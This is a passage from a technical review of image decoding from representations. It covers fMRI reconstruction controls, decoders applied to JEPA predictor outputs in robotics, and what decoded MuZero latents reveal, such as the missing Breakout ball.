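| Takagi and Nishimoto | 50.2 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 57.3 |

The results for seen pictures partly confirm the critique. MindEye, MindEye2, MIRAGE and Brain-Diffuser all did 7 to 17 points worse on shapes than on scenes, while iCNN did slightly better on shapes. But MindEye and MIRAGE beat iCNN even on shapes, so their pictures of shapes depend on the scan to some extent. The test was a choice between two pictures, so it doesn't show whether the details are right.

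MindEye2 was the best method for seen scenes but performed at chance for imagined shapes. Zhang and colleagues infer that a method's rank on seen pictures may not predict its rank on imagined ones, and they report that simpler linear decoders transferred better than complex ones. They treat this as a reason for further tests, since the numbers come from two separate reports. The benchmark has only 18 items, and five of its six scenes come from the NSD test photographs, which participants had seen repeatedly.

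Deeprecon also includes imagined pictures. Shen and colleagues found that raters matched iCNN's reconstructions of imagined shapes to the right shape in 83 per cent of cases, while a pixel comparison did so in only 52 per cent. Reconstructions of imagined photographs were poor. A later method raised pairwise identification for imagined photographs from 50 to 76 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the evaluation scored each method with that method's own similarity measure, which makes the comparison circular.

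### A control with the wrong scan

Zhang and colleagues propose a number for how far a result depends on the brain. They run the trained pipeline once with the correct scan x and once with another trial's scan x₀, keeping the generator's random noise the same. If S is the score against the target picture, the neural dependence is

Λ = E[S(x)] − E[S(x₀)]

The share of the result that depends on having the right scan is Λ divided by the amount by which E[S(x)] exceeds chance. x₀ is a pattern that a brain produced, unlike a shuffled scan, so the translator receives the kind of input it trained on.

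The choice of x₀ determines what the test can show. Suppose a method identifies the right picture in 90 per cent of cases, where chance is 50 per cent. With scans from other categories it scores 50 per cent, so Λ is 40 points and all of its performance above chance depends on the scan. With scans of different pictures from the same category it scores 88 per cent, so Λ is 2 points and nearly all of what the method recovered was the category. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report both comparisons. They add that even a clear result within a category doesn't prove every visible detail is right, and that nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data.

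They also checked ten studies against a ten-item reporting checklist, and none reported every item. One study fully reported a null control (a test with the signal removed or mismatched), and five reported one in part. No study reported how well its generator recovers photographs from their true features, or how much the training and test pictures overlap. Some of the studies appeared before anyone had raised these concerns, and the scores come from a single pass. The original teams could run the missing tests without new scans.

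### What carries over to artificial embeddings

Errors from the generator and from scoring apply equally to pictures decoded from frozen networks. Brain-Diffuser reached most of its apparent quality with only about 50 numbers, and LeWorldModel's embedding has 192. A plausible picture decoded from such an embedding is therefore weak evidence that the embedding contains any particular detail. Researchers could repeat the *BrainBits* experiment on any embedding by compressing it before decoding and recording which details disappear.

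Output dimension collapse can also occur when researchers connect a model to a ready-made generator. For example, they might use frames from one simulated task to fit a linear regression from a world model's latent states to CLIP embeddings, then pass the predictions to Stable Diffusion. Every prediction would be a weighted sum of the CLIP embeddings of those frames, so the image for an unexpected latent state would show a mixture of familiar scenes.

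Decoding a frozen encoder avoids two problems of decoding brain activity, scarce data and noise. A person can spend 40 hours in a scanner and yield training data for fewer than 10,000 distinct photographs, while researchers can run a frozen encoder on millions. DINOv2's patch tokens for one image contain 196,608 numbers, and ImageNet has more than six times that many training photographs (1.28 million). Averaging three scans reduces the variance of independent noise only to a third, whereas a frozen encoder returns the same vector for the same image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

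Researchers can also test a network in ways that are impractical with a person. To re-encode a reconstruction with a brain, they would have to bring the participant back and show them the picture in the scanner. A network can re-encode it in a fraction of a second, and can encode pictures of the same dog on grass and on snow just as quickly.

A missing detail has more possible causes in a reconstruction from a brain scan than in one from a frozen encoder. If a red mug loses its colour in a reconstruction from a scan, the brain may not have represented the colour, fMRI may not have measured it, the model that translates the scan into the generator's input may have lost it, or the generator may have ignored it. With a frozen encoder and a decoder trained directly on its embeddings, either the embedding lacks the colour or the decoder failed to extract it, and researchers can train a better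 decoder to find out which.

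## Decoding the predictions of I-JEPA and V-JEPA

The predictors of I-JEPA and V-JEPA compute embeddings for content the encoder has not received, such as a hidden part of a photograph or the next frame of a video. Researchers can decode these embeddings like any others, but there may be no image for which the encoder would produce them. The decoded picture depends on what the predictor got right, what it left uncertain, and how the decoder handles a vector unlike those in its training data.

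### What a predictor returns when several outcomes are possible

I-JEPA's predictor learns from squared error, so its best output, like a regression decoder's, is an average, here of all target embeddings s that could go with a context c:

ŝ = E[s | c]

V-JEPA 2's absolute error favours the median of each number instead.

The average of several embeddings need not decode into a blur. Suppose a robot arm nudges a cup, which is equally likely to slide to the left or the right end of a tray. What the average describes depends on how the encoder stores the position:

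- If a single number records it, with −1 for left and +1 for right, the average is 0. This is the embedding of a cup in the middle of the tray, an ordinary scene that will not happen.
- If one number stands for "left" and another for "right", the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which may match no image at all.

The median can hide the alternatives completely, as in the ball example. If the cup goes left 60 per cent of the time, the median in the second case is (1, 0), which is exactly the embedding of a cup on the left.

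A short predicted embedding can be a sign that the predictor has averaged several possible outcomes. If k equally likely outcomes have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two outcomes and 0.5 for four. Some predictors remove this sign, including those in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on robot videos. Their last layer rescales every output vector to a fixed mean and variance, so an average is as long as a real embedding. The average of two outcomes at right angles still has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each of them.

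A predictor may average over possible outcomes because the context leaves the outcome open, or because the predictor is too small or too briefly trained to predict which one will follow. An averaged prediction does not show which cause applies, and the training loss does not distinguish between them.

### What a decoder makes of an undecided prediction

How a decoder renders such a prediction depends on its type and on the embeddings it trained on. Four JEPA models illustrate the options:

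| Model | What it predicts | Predictor's loss | Decoder | Decoder trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | hidden blocks of a photograph | squared error | diffusion (RCDM) | predictions, according to the main text |
| V-JEPA | hidden regions of a video | absolute error | diffusion | predictions |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | the next frame after a robot's action | absolute error | regression | embeddings of real frames |
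| RoboJEPA | the next frame after a robot's action | absolute error | diffusion | embeddings of real frames |

A regression decoder trained on real embeddings a and b has no training example halfway between them. If it happens to behave almost linearly there, then

D(½a + ½b) ≈ ½D(a) + ½D(b)

and the picture shows two half-transparent cups. A generative decoder trained on real embeddings has learned to draw realistic scenes, so it will more probably draw one solid cup. If the cup is on the left in some samples and on the right in others, a viewer can see that the prediction was undecided. If it is in the same place every time, the picture looks as certain as one decoded from a photograph's embedding.

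A generative decoder trained on the predictor's own outputs learns p(x | ŝ), the distribution of images that occurred when the predictor returned ŝ. With enough training, it should draw the cup at each end of the tray half the time. But it also learns to correct the predictor's regular mistakes. If the predictor always places the cup 2 centimetres too low, the decoder learns to draw it 2 centimetres higher, and the mistake never appears in a picture. A decoder trained on real embeddings is therefore better at showing consistent errors, though worse at showing the predictor's uncertainty.

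### Decoders trained on predictions

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* tests whether I-JEPA's predictor captures positional uncertainty, which arises because the visible part of a photograph often does not determine exactly where the hidden parts of an object are. The team froze the context encoder and the predictor, averaged the predictor's outputs for one hidden block into a single vector, and used an RCDM to generate several images from that vector. They trained each RCDM for 300,000 iterations with its default settings. The main text says that they trained the decoder on the averaged predictions, but the appendix says that they trained it on each image's own embedding, as is usual for an RCDM, and fed it the predictions afterwards. If the appendix is right, the decoder would never have learned which images match a prediction that leaves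 an object's position uncertain.

In the published examples, the samples for a hidden block showed the same object part in the same pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while fine detail and background varied. The paper concludes that the predictor correctly captures positional uncertainty, produces high-level object parts in the right pose, and discards low-level detail.

The agreement between samples is reasonable evidence that the predicted vector encoded the kind of object, since a decoder without that information would not draw a bird every time. The evidence for pose is weaker, because birds often appear in the same few poses and the decoder's prior could supply one of them. The team could have tested this by mirroring the photograph. If the samples then faced the other way, the pose must have come from the prediction.

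The variation between samples is harder to interpret because it may not come from the predictor. The encoder used here, a ViT-H/14, divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches, so a block covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image contains roughly 38 to 51 patches. Averaging their predicted vectors removes most of the layout, so an object part could move between samples even if the predictor had placed it exactly. To separate the two effects, researchers could average the target encoder's true embeddings for the same block, decode the result, and check whether those samples vary less.

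The paper shows decoded target-encoder embeddings, but for whole images. Those samples also kept objects and poses while low-level detail and background varied. They didn't involve the predictor, so some of the missing detail was probably lost in the encoder, the averaging or the decoder. The predictor may lose more, since it compresses the encoder's wider vectors to 384 numbers per patch.

Checking whether the uncertainty is *correct* requires a different test, which compares the spread of the samples with the spread of real outcomes. A simple version is to measure the height of an object part in nine samples and in the original photograph. If the samples vary as much as they should, the original is equally likely to have any rank among the ten values, so it should be the highest or the lowest in 20 per cent of photographs. A much larger share would mean that the samples vary too little,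 and a much smaller share that they vary too much.

Comparing a decoded prediction with the hidden block pixel by pixel would be misleading. I-JEPA's target encoder processes the whole photograph before training selects the blocks, so a block's embedding can contain information about the rest of the picture. A perfect prediction for a block containing only a wing could therefore decode into an entire bird. Encoding the whole image first also improves the model. When the rest of the image was hidden before the target encoder ran, a classifier trained on 1 per cent of ImageNet's labels reached 56.1 per cent accuracy instead of 67.3 per cent.

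For comparison, the team decoded the embeddings of MSN, a model trained to give altered and partly hidden copies of a photograph the same embedding. The samples varied more in the pose, size and number of objects than those from I-JEPA, and the team inferred that MSN discards much of the local structure that I-JEPA keeps. The two encoders also differed in size and patch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training method, although one would expect this result from MSN's training. The comparison tested only the encoders, not I-JEPA's predictor.

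The 2024 V-JEPA paper, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, used a stricter design for video. Its diffusion decoder received only the features predicted for the hidden regions, and none from the visible ones. From several samples per clip, the team inferred that the predictions fit the visible surroundings. They reported that objects appeared in varying places but moved consistently, and that some stayed the same after being partly covered.

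The decoder does not receive the visible regions, so any match between the filled region and its surroundings must have come through the predicted features. A decoder that received the visible regions could have continued the edges and colours at the border of the hidden region. Smooth motion inside the region is weaker evidence, because a decoder trained on videos learns that objects usually move smoothly and keep their shape. The published samples are a small selection, so they show that the predictor can produce such features, but not how often it does.

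### A regression decoder applied to predicted robot videos

V-JEPA 2-AC combines V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder with a new predictor that also receives the robot's position and its next action. Assran and colleagues trained this predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID, videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They trained a decoder to reconstruct DROID frames from the encoder's embeddings, using squared pixel error, and then applied it unchanged to the predictor's outputs. They chose a simple decoder that handles one frame at a time without sampling because they wanted to use the pictures to interpret the model.

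They compared real frames with two rows of decoded ones, the first from the real frames' embeddings and the second from the model's predictions. The model made these predictions from a single starting frame and the actions the robot had taken. *LePlanner* uses the same three-row design. The background was blurred even when the decoder received real embeddings, which the team attributes partly to the decoder's limited capacity. In the predicted frames, the arm moved while the shelf behind it stayed in place. A cup in the closed gripper moved with the arm but ended up slightly lower than in the real video. A decoder trained on predictions might have learned to correct this error.

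The team then ran the same movements with an open gripper, and the predicted cup stayed where it was. This is the strongest evidence among the pictures because the starting frame, the movements and the decoder were the same, and the decoder never received the actions, so the difference must have come from the predicted embeddings. This one scene supports the claim that the predictor has learned to move an object along with a closed gripper and to leave it behind when the gripper is open. That claim is narrower than the one Assran and colleagues make, which is that the pictures show a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics.

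Blur in these pictures can come from the encoder, the decoder or an uncertain prediction. Only the extra blur in the predicted row is a sign of uncertainty, and a lack of extra blur does not prove that the predictor was certain. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC uses absolute error, so when two outcomes are possible it can return the embedding of the more likely one alone.

In a second test, which used no decoder, Assran and colleagues took a starting frame and a goal frame, varied the action given to the predictor, and measured how far each predicted embedding lay from the goal's embedding. The closest prediction came from a movement of about 5 centimetres, whereas the true movement was 10 centimetres in the same direction. They conclude that the model infers the effects of actions reasonably well, but in this example the length of the movement was off by a factor of two, an error a viewer might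 easily miss in a decoded picture.

The robot experiments also show why realistic pictures are a poor guide to useful predictions. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA that they had fine-tuned on the same robot data. They used both models to plan a robot's actions, with the following success rates in one laboratory:

| Task | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
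|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos generates video directly, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needs a separate decoder to produce pictures. The comparison somewhat favours V-JEPA 2-AC, because its planner evaluated 800 candidate plans per round and the Cosmos planner only 80. Even with fewer candidates, Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. With ten trials per task, small differences mean little, but the gaps in picking up and placing objects are large.

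### A diffusion decoder that also generates motion

RoboJEPA uses the same general approach on a larger scale. Its encoder, a frozen V-JEPA 2.1, turns each 240 × 320 frame into a 15 × 20 grid of vectors with 1,664 numbers each, or almost 500,000 numbers in total, about twice as many as the frame has colour values. Zholus and colleagues trained their decoder on these embeddings alone, so no gradient reached the encoder or the predictor. The decoder is a diffusion model with about 800 million parameters. It generates the compressed codes of the Cosmos tokenizer, a video autoencoder whose own frozen decoder turns the codes into frames.

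RoboJEPA predicts five embeddings per second, and the decoder turns them into video at 20 frames per second. The training clips had 33 frames, but the decoder received embeddings for only nine of them and had to fill in the other 24. Zholus and colleagues write that the decoder "also imagines unseen motion", and they argue that little moves in the gaps of a fifth of a second. That is plausible for a slowly moving arm but less so for brief events, such as a gripper touching an object. If the contact falls between two predicted embeddings, the decoder has invented the frames that show it.

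The decoder also processes several moments together, so each frame's codes depend on those of its neighbours. This makes the video smoother but could hide sudden jumps in the predicted embeddings. To assess the predictor, researchers should look at the frames that correspond to its embeddings and ideally also decode each one separately.

Diffusion decoders usually take many denoising steps, but this one takes two, or four when it produces video continuously. Zholus and colleagues explain that the V-JEPA embeddings fix most of the appearance, so the distribution of possible outputs for each embedding is "nearly unimodal", meaning it has roughly one peak. Using so few steps saves time, but it also affects how to interpret the pictures. The sampler starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the video, and the network learns to predict the clean codes by minimizing squared error.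 Its first estimate is therefore the average of all codes that fit the embedding, which is also what a regression decoder produces.

The second step cannot always turn this average into a definite choice. Suppose one number in the code is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the first estimate is 0. If the second step starts with equal parts of signal and noise (ᾱ = 0.5), an ideal network returns tanh(ε), where ε is the sampler's random noise. About 38 per cent of the results then lie between −0.46 and 0.46, although the number can only be −1 or +1. This problem disappears when the distribution has a single peak, which is why two steps can be enough for embeddings of real frames. They may not be enough for a predicted embedding, which may be ambiguous in ways that no real embedding is.

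Using few steps can also limit what repeated sampling shows. If the decoder gives nearly the same output for every starting noise, drawing ten videos from a prediction will not reveal that the predictor was uncertain. The researcher may see ten copies of the same sharp compromise, like the cup in the middle of the tray. RoboJEPA's decoder does avoid the distortion that guidance can cause. The team uses no guidance by default because they consider this the most faithful setting for visualisation.

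Zholus and colleagues decoded predictions from models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using the same starting frames, recorded actions, encoder and decoder for every model. They infer that larger models follow the real movement more accurately, preserve objects and fine detail, and keep several camera views consistent. Only the larger models showed contact between gripper and object and the folding of cloth-like objects, while the smaller ones blurred these interactions.

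Because all the models share one decoder, its prior cannot explain why the 8-billion-parameter model's pictures show contact and a smaller model's do not. A diffusion decoder normally produces sharp pictures, so blur from the smaller models suggests that their predictions were averages or otherwise unlike real embeddings. Researchers could test this by decoding the same predictions with 50 steps instead of two. If the blur turned into several different sharp outcomes, the prediction had not determined the outcome.

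The pictures are less informative about how accurate the best predictions are in absolute terms. The reference row in the comparison strips is the real video, so a difference between it and the 8-billion-parameter model's row may come from the predictor, the encoder or the decoder. A row of decoded embeddings of the real frames, as in the V-JEPA 2-AC pictures, would help separate these causes. The decoder was also trained only at 240 × 320 pixels, but some strips come from predictions at 480 × 640, which makes faults in those strips harder to attribute.

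Measurements without a decoder support the main conclusion. A real robot arm lifted an object in 2 per cent of attempts with the smallest model and 50 per cent with the largest, although the rate fell from 40 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 30 per cent at 4 billion. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so a difference of 10 points could be due to chance. Zholus and colleagues observed that only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. This fits the decoded videos, which showed contact with objects only at larger model sizes.

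The averaging also shows up in the prediction error. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the error as training compute increased, and the curve levelled off at about 0.2 for real robot videos. A predictor that returns one answer can't avoid some error when several futures are possible. But part of the 0.2 floor came from the training method, because the floor fell when the team added training on ten-step predictions and higher-resolution images.

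### Predictors that sample embeddings

A predictor can avoid averaging by taking random noise ξ as an additional input and returning a different embedding for each draw:

s̃ = g(c, ξ)

If training succeeds, half of the draws describe a cup on the left of the tray, half describe a cup on the right, and each draw resembles a real embedding. Boduljak and colleagues built a predictor of this kind for DINO features. Zholus and colleagues also mention a 2026 evaluation by Nilaksh and colleagues in which diffusion world models, which generate predictions by sampling, performed strongly with V-JEPA 2.1 features.

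Sampling makes decoded pictures easier to interpret because it separates two sources of variation. For any measurable property x of the picture, such as the cup's position,

Var(x) = Var(E[x | s̃]) + E[Var(x | s̃)]

The first term is the variation between predicted embeddings, and the second is the variation from the decoder's noise when the embedding is fixed. Researchers can estimate both by drawing, for example, ten embeddings and decoding each one ten times. If the cup moves only when the embedding changes, the uncertainty about its position comes from the predictor. If the grain of the tray's wood changes between pictures of the same embedding, the embedding does not record the grain. With a deterministic predictor the first term is always zero, so a decoder trained on real embeddings cannot reliably show what the predictor left undetermined.

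Sampling from the predictor does not guarantee that its uncertainty is right. The samples may all describe the same outcome, or include outcomes that cannot happen. The ranking test described for I-JEPA also applies here, and researchers can run it on the embeddings before decoding them. A single decoded sample is also no more trustworthy than a decoded average, because it looks equally sharp whether the future it shows has a probability of 90 per cent or 5 per cent.

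Averaging can hide differences between actions that matter for planning, and these differences don't appear in the decoded pictures. Suppose one action leaves the cup 10 centimetres past its goal every time, while another puts it on the goal half the time and 20 centimetres past it otherwise. If the embedding records position as a single number and the predictor returns the average, both actions produce the same predicted embedding. The decoded pictures are then identical, and a planner that compares the prediction with the goal cannot distinguish the reliable action from the unreliable one.

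However, deterministic predictors need much less computation. When RoboJEPA chooses a new plan on the real robot, it tests 4,096 candidate five-step plans in each of ten rounds, for a total of 204,800 predictions. A sampling predictor would need several draws per candidate to estimate its risk, and a diffusion-based one would need several network passes per draw. With eight draws and four passes per draw, the planner would need 32 times as much computation. Zholus and colleagues kept RoboJEPA deterministic to simplify the study of scaling, and they note that at high resolution it is useful to predict more than 10,000 vectors in a single pass.

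## Decoding the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC

A JEPA predictor learns to match the embedding of a scene, whatever the scene contains. MuZero and TD-MPC learn mostly from rewards, so their latent states can leave out anything that has no effect on rewards. If a decoded picture lacks an object, the decoder may have failed to draw it, or the latent state may have omitted it because it didn't affect rewards.

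### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues introduced the term "value-equivalent model" in 2020, according to de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. The definition relies on the Bellman backup, the standard way of scoring an action a in a situation s:

(Tv)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v is the total reward the agent expects from then on, and γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Two models of an environment are value-equivalent if they give the same backups for the behaviours and value functions of interest.

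Reacher, a standard simulated task, shows how much information a value-equivalent model can discard. A two-link arm moves in a plane around a fixed shoulder joint and earns a reward when its fingertip touches a small target. Rotating the arm and target together by 90 degrees around the shoulder changes the image, but the same joint torques still lead to the same rewards at the same times. A value-equivalent model can therefore give both scenes the same latent state. If it did so for all rotations, a regression decoder would return the average of the rotated images, a blurred disc with no visible arm or target, even if the agent played perfectly.

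Two situations can share a latent without causing prediction errors only if every sequence of actions leads to the same rewards, values and best moves in both. Having the same current reward and value is not enough. Suppose the target is three steps to the left in one scene and three steps to the right in another, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, both scenes have a value of 0.9² = 0.81. But moving three steps left reaches the target in only one of them, so a model with a single latent for both would have to predict a reward of 0.5 and would be wrong each time.

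Value equivalence allows a model to merge such situations but does not require it. An agent that also records the arm's absolute angle has an equally low loss, so only experiments can show whether trained agents discard such details.

### What the losses require

MuZero consists of three networks. The representation network turns an observation into a latent state. The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network returns a policy (a probability for each move) and a value. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations by applying the dynamics network repeatedly and evaluating the results with the prediction network. In training, it starts from a real observation, follows the K actions that the agent actually took, and minimises

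L = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵛ(Gₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

The predicted policy pₖ should match π, the policy the search produced. The predicted value vₖ should match G, which is the final result in board games and the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest in Atari games. The predicted reward rₖ should match the real reward u, and the last term keeps the weights θ small.

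Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe the current version of TD-MPC. It plans by simulating many action sequences in latent space. Its encoder h turns an observation o into a latent z, and its dynamics network predicts the next latent, ẑ. The loss is

L = E Σₜ λᵗ ( ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(h(oₜ₊₁))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) )

The first term is the embedding prediction loss, where sg (stop-gradient) means that the encoder's output is a fixed target. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which TD-MPC2 applies to rewards and values sorted into bins. The value target is qₜ = rₜ + γ · Q̄(ẑₜ₊₁, p(ẑₜ₊₁)), the reward received plus the agent's discounted estimate of future rewards. Training on this target is called temporal-difference learning. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the value network, p is the policy network, and λ gives later steps less weight. The policy network has a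 separate loss, whose gradients do not reach the encoder.

| Loss term | What the latent has to contain |
|---|---|
| Policy (MuZero) | Which moves are good now and over the next K steps |
| Value (both) | How much reward to expect |
| Reward (both) | Which actions earn a reward in the next few steps |
| Embedding prediction (TD-MPC2) | Whatever helps to predict the next latent |

None of these terms rewards visual detail as such. Embedding prediction covers the whole latent, but its target contains only what the encoder has kept, so the prediction gets no worse if the encoder drops the colour of the floor from every frame. Embedding prediction can still lead the encoder to keep more about things that already matter. For example, if the latent records a pole's angle because the reward depends on it, predicting the next angle requires the pole's speed as well.

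Hansen and colleagues deliberately left out reconstruction, arguing that predicting raw observations far into the future is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. An image decoder makes most sense for an agent that learned from images, but they tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks mostly using joint positions, speeds and similar quantities as input, and on only ten tasks using images.

### Plotting MuZero's latent space

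De Vries and colleagues trained MuZero on two small control problems. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it rocks a weak car back and forth until it gets up a hill. Each latent had only four or eight numbers. The team plotted them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

In MountainCar, the latent space reproduced much of the grid of car positions and speeds, with some parts stretched and others compressed, although the agent had learned only from rewards. States with similar positions and speeds but very different values lay far apart, because the car cannot get directly from one to the other. This shows that a value-equivalent model can keep information it was not directly trained to predict. However, a MountainCar state consists of only two numbers, both of which matter for the reward,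 so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens to the details of an image.

The team also computed the latents of a successful run in two ways, by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first one and letting the dynamics network predict the rest. The two sequences should represent the same situations, but across experiments they repeatedly passed through different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss has no term that compares a predicted latent with the encoding of the real observation. A post-hoc decoder trained only on encoded observations could therefore receive off-distribution latents from the dynamics network, even when the predicted rewards and values are right.

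The team tried two extra loss terms to bring the paths together. One pulled each predicted latent towards the encoding of the real observation, and the other trained a decoder to recover the observation from the predicted latent. Both brought the paths closer and sped up learning in MountainCar, but neither helped in CartPole. The team used the decoder only for training and drew its conclusions about the latent space from the PCA plots.

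They also tested agents that observed the environment only every few steps and relied on their own predictions in between. All versions, including plain MuZero, still solved MountainCar when they observed only every tenth step. This suggests that a latent can drift away from the region where the encoder's outputs lie and still be good enough for choosing actions, though the test used only one training run per version.

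### A decoder trained along with MuZero

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded MuZero's latents into game boards and video frames. They trained agents on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The Atari agents received the last eight frames at 96 × 96 pixels, and the decoder reconstructed only the current one.

The team added the decoder's error to MuZero's loss with a weight of 1 for board games and 25 for Atari, where the pictures are more complex. For Atari, they also added a consistency loss, which aligns predicted latents with encoded ones. For comparison, they trained an agent without a decoder on each game. The board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the decoder-free agent fixed at 1000, and the Atari scores are averages over the last 100 training games.

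| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4528.7 | 3732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on overall playing strength. This is a fair reading, because the differences go both ways and training runs vary a lot. When they trained more Go agents with different weights for the two extra losses, the agents' ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend. Breakout scores similarly ranged from 331 to 384.

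The decoded boards were accurate for positions from late in training. The Atari frames showed the outlines of most objects, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred and the ball in Breakout was missing. The decoded images were worse for positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely encountered. Some boards showed blurred stones in the wrong places, and some Breakout frames lacked bricks.

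The team then let the dynamics network predict up to 20 steps ahead and decoded its predictions. The agents had trained on predictions of up to five steps. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps and were blurred at step 20, while the Atari frames lost moving objects and score displays much sooner. The team also compared whole games by projecting the decoded frames with PCA. In Atari, predictions made five steps earlier stayed close to the real game, but predictions made from the first frame did not. In the board games, both stayed close.

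The agent's evaluations could stay accurate even when the decoded pictures were blurred. In a Gomoku search tree, the team found boards for impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or a move made after the game had ended. These boards were blurred, as expected, because the agent had never trained on such latents. But the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of the game, so the latents still encoded who had won.

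### What joint training changes

This decoder is not post-hoc, because its gradient also trains the representation and dynamics networks. The pictures are therefore evidence about a modified agent. If a decoded frame shows the wall of bricks in the right state, an ordinary MuZero agent still might not retain the wall. This is true even if the two agents play equally well, because their latents can differ.

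In the team's experiments, the pictures depended heavily on the loss weights. Breakout frames were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better with 25 or more, and the consistency loss also made them markedly clearer. A higher decoder weight may have made the latents retain more, or it may only have trained the decoder faster. If the agent had been frozen, only the decoder could have improved.

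Joint training also makes the decline after five steps harder to interpret. The decoder had trained on latents predicted up to five steps ahead, so it could correct the dynamics network's regular mistakes within that range. Beyond it, both networks were making predictions they had not been trained for. Guei and colleagues measured errors without the decoder by comparing predicted latents, policies and values with those computed from real frames. These errors also generally grew with the number of steps, so the dynamics network does get worse, but the pictures don't show how fast.

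A post-hoc version would take little extra compute, because Guei and colleagues already had an agent trained without a decoder for every game. They could freeze each agent, store its latents for a large set of frames and train a decoder to reconstruct the frames from the latents. If the pictures matched the published ones, joint training would have made little difference.

### The missing ball

The Breakout decoder shows no ball, even when it decodes a latent encoded directly from a real frame. Yet the agent scores about 359 points, where a full wall of bricks is worth 432, so it must be returning the ball many times.

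MuZero's search starts from the latent and doesn't use the frame again, so the agent can react to the ball only through the latent. Unless the agent has memorised a fixed sequence of moves, the latent must contain something that depends on the ball, though it need not contain the ball's position. The paddle can move left, move right or stay, so specifying the best move takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A latent could store "move left" and the expected score without storing where the ball is.

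There are at least three explanations for the empty picture, and they can overlap.

**The latent does not retain the ball's position.** To test this, researchers could freeze the agent, read the ball's true coordinates from the game's memory and train a probe to predict them from the latent. A good player keeps the paddle under the ball, so the paddle's position alone is enough to guess the ball's position fairly well. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with one that receives only the positions of the paddle and bricks. They should also include games with some random moves, in which the paddle is often not under the ball.

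**The latent retains the ball, but the ball is too small to affect the pixel loss much.** The ball covers about 2 × 4 pixels, or 0.024 per cent, of the original 160 × 210 screen. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out raises the mean squared error by at most 0.00024. A frame that is perfect except for the missing ball would still have a PSNR of at least 36 decibels. This is Morihira and colleagues' objection to pixel error, that the background outweighs a small but important object. A higher decoder weight doesn't help much, because it scales the error of every pixel equally and leaves the ball's share unchanged.

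Uncertainty about the ball's position makes this worse. If the latent narrows the position down to n equally likely places, the decoder's best output is a ball of brightness 1/n in each, which lowers the ball's error only from 1 to 1 − 1/n. With ten places, drawing ten almost invisible balls reduces an already tiny error by only a tenth. The decoded picture can therefore look empty even when the latent records roughly where the ball is.

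To test this explanation, researchers could train a new decoder on the frozen latents and weight errors on the ball's pixels about 4,000 times as heavily as other errors, so that the ball matters as much as the rest of the frame. Such a decoder might learn to draw a ball in every picture, so they would need to check whether the drawn ball is closer to the true position than one drawn from a shuffled latent.

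**The agent may not need the ball's position.** Researchers could test this by moving only the ball in all eight input frames and checking whether the policy and value change. They should test a ball just above the paddle separately from one rising towards the bricks, because the best move may not depend on where a rising ball is. A stricter test changes only the latent, by removing the direction from which the probe reads the ball's position. If the agent's moves then change, it uses that information.

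| Moving the ball changes the agent's moves | Probe finds the ball | Reweighted decoder draws it correctly | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Retained and used, but the original pixel loss hid it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Retained and used, but the decoder is too weak |
| Yes | No | No | The latent probably records what to do about the ball, not where it is |
| No | Yes | Yes | Retained, but not used in the situations tested |
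| No | No | No | Neither retained nor needed, so the score needs another explanation, such as memorised moves |

Guei and colleagues ran none of these tests. They suggest more generally that complex Atari images are hard for the networks to learn. The high score makes it unlikely that the latent lost the ball completely, and the arithmetic shows that leaving the ball out of the image barely raised the decoder's pixel loss. The latent therefore most probably contains at least rough information about the ball, which the decoder didn't draw because of the pixel loss. Pong is a partial counterexample, because its ball is also tiny and its decoder did draw it, though blurred. But little else changes on Pong's screen, so its decoder may have had more capacity to spare for the ball.

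### What researchers have recovered from TD-MPC latents

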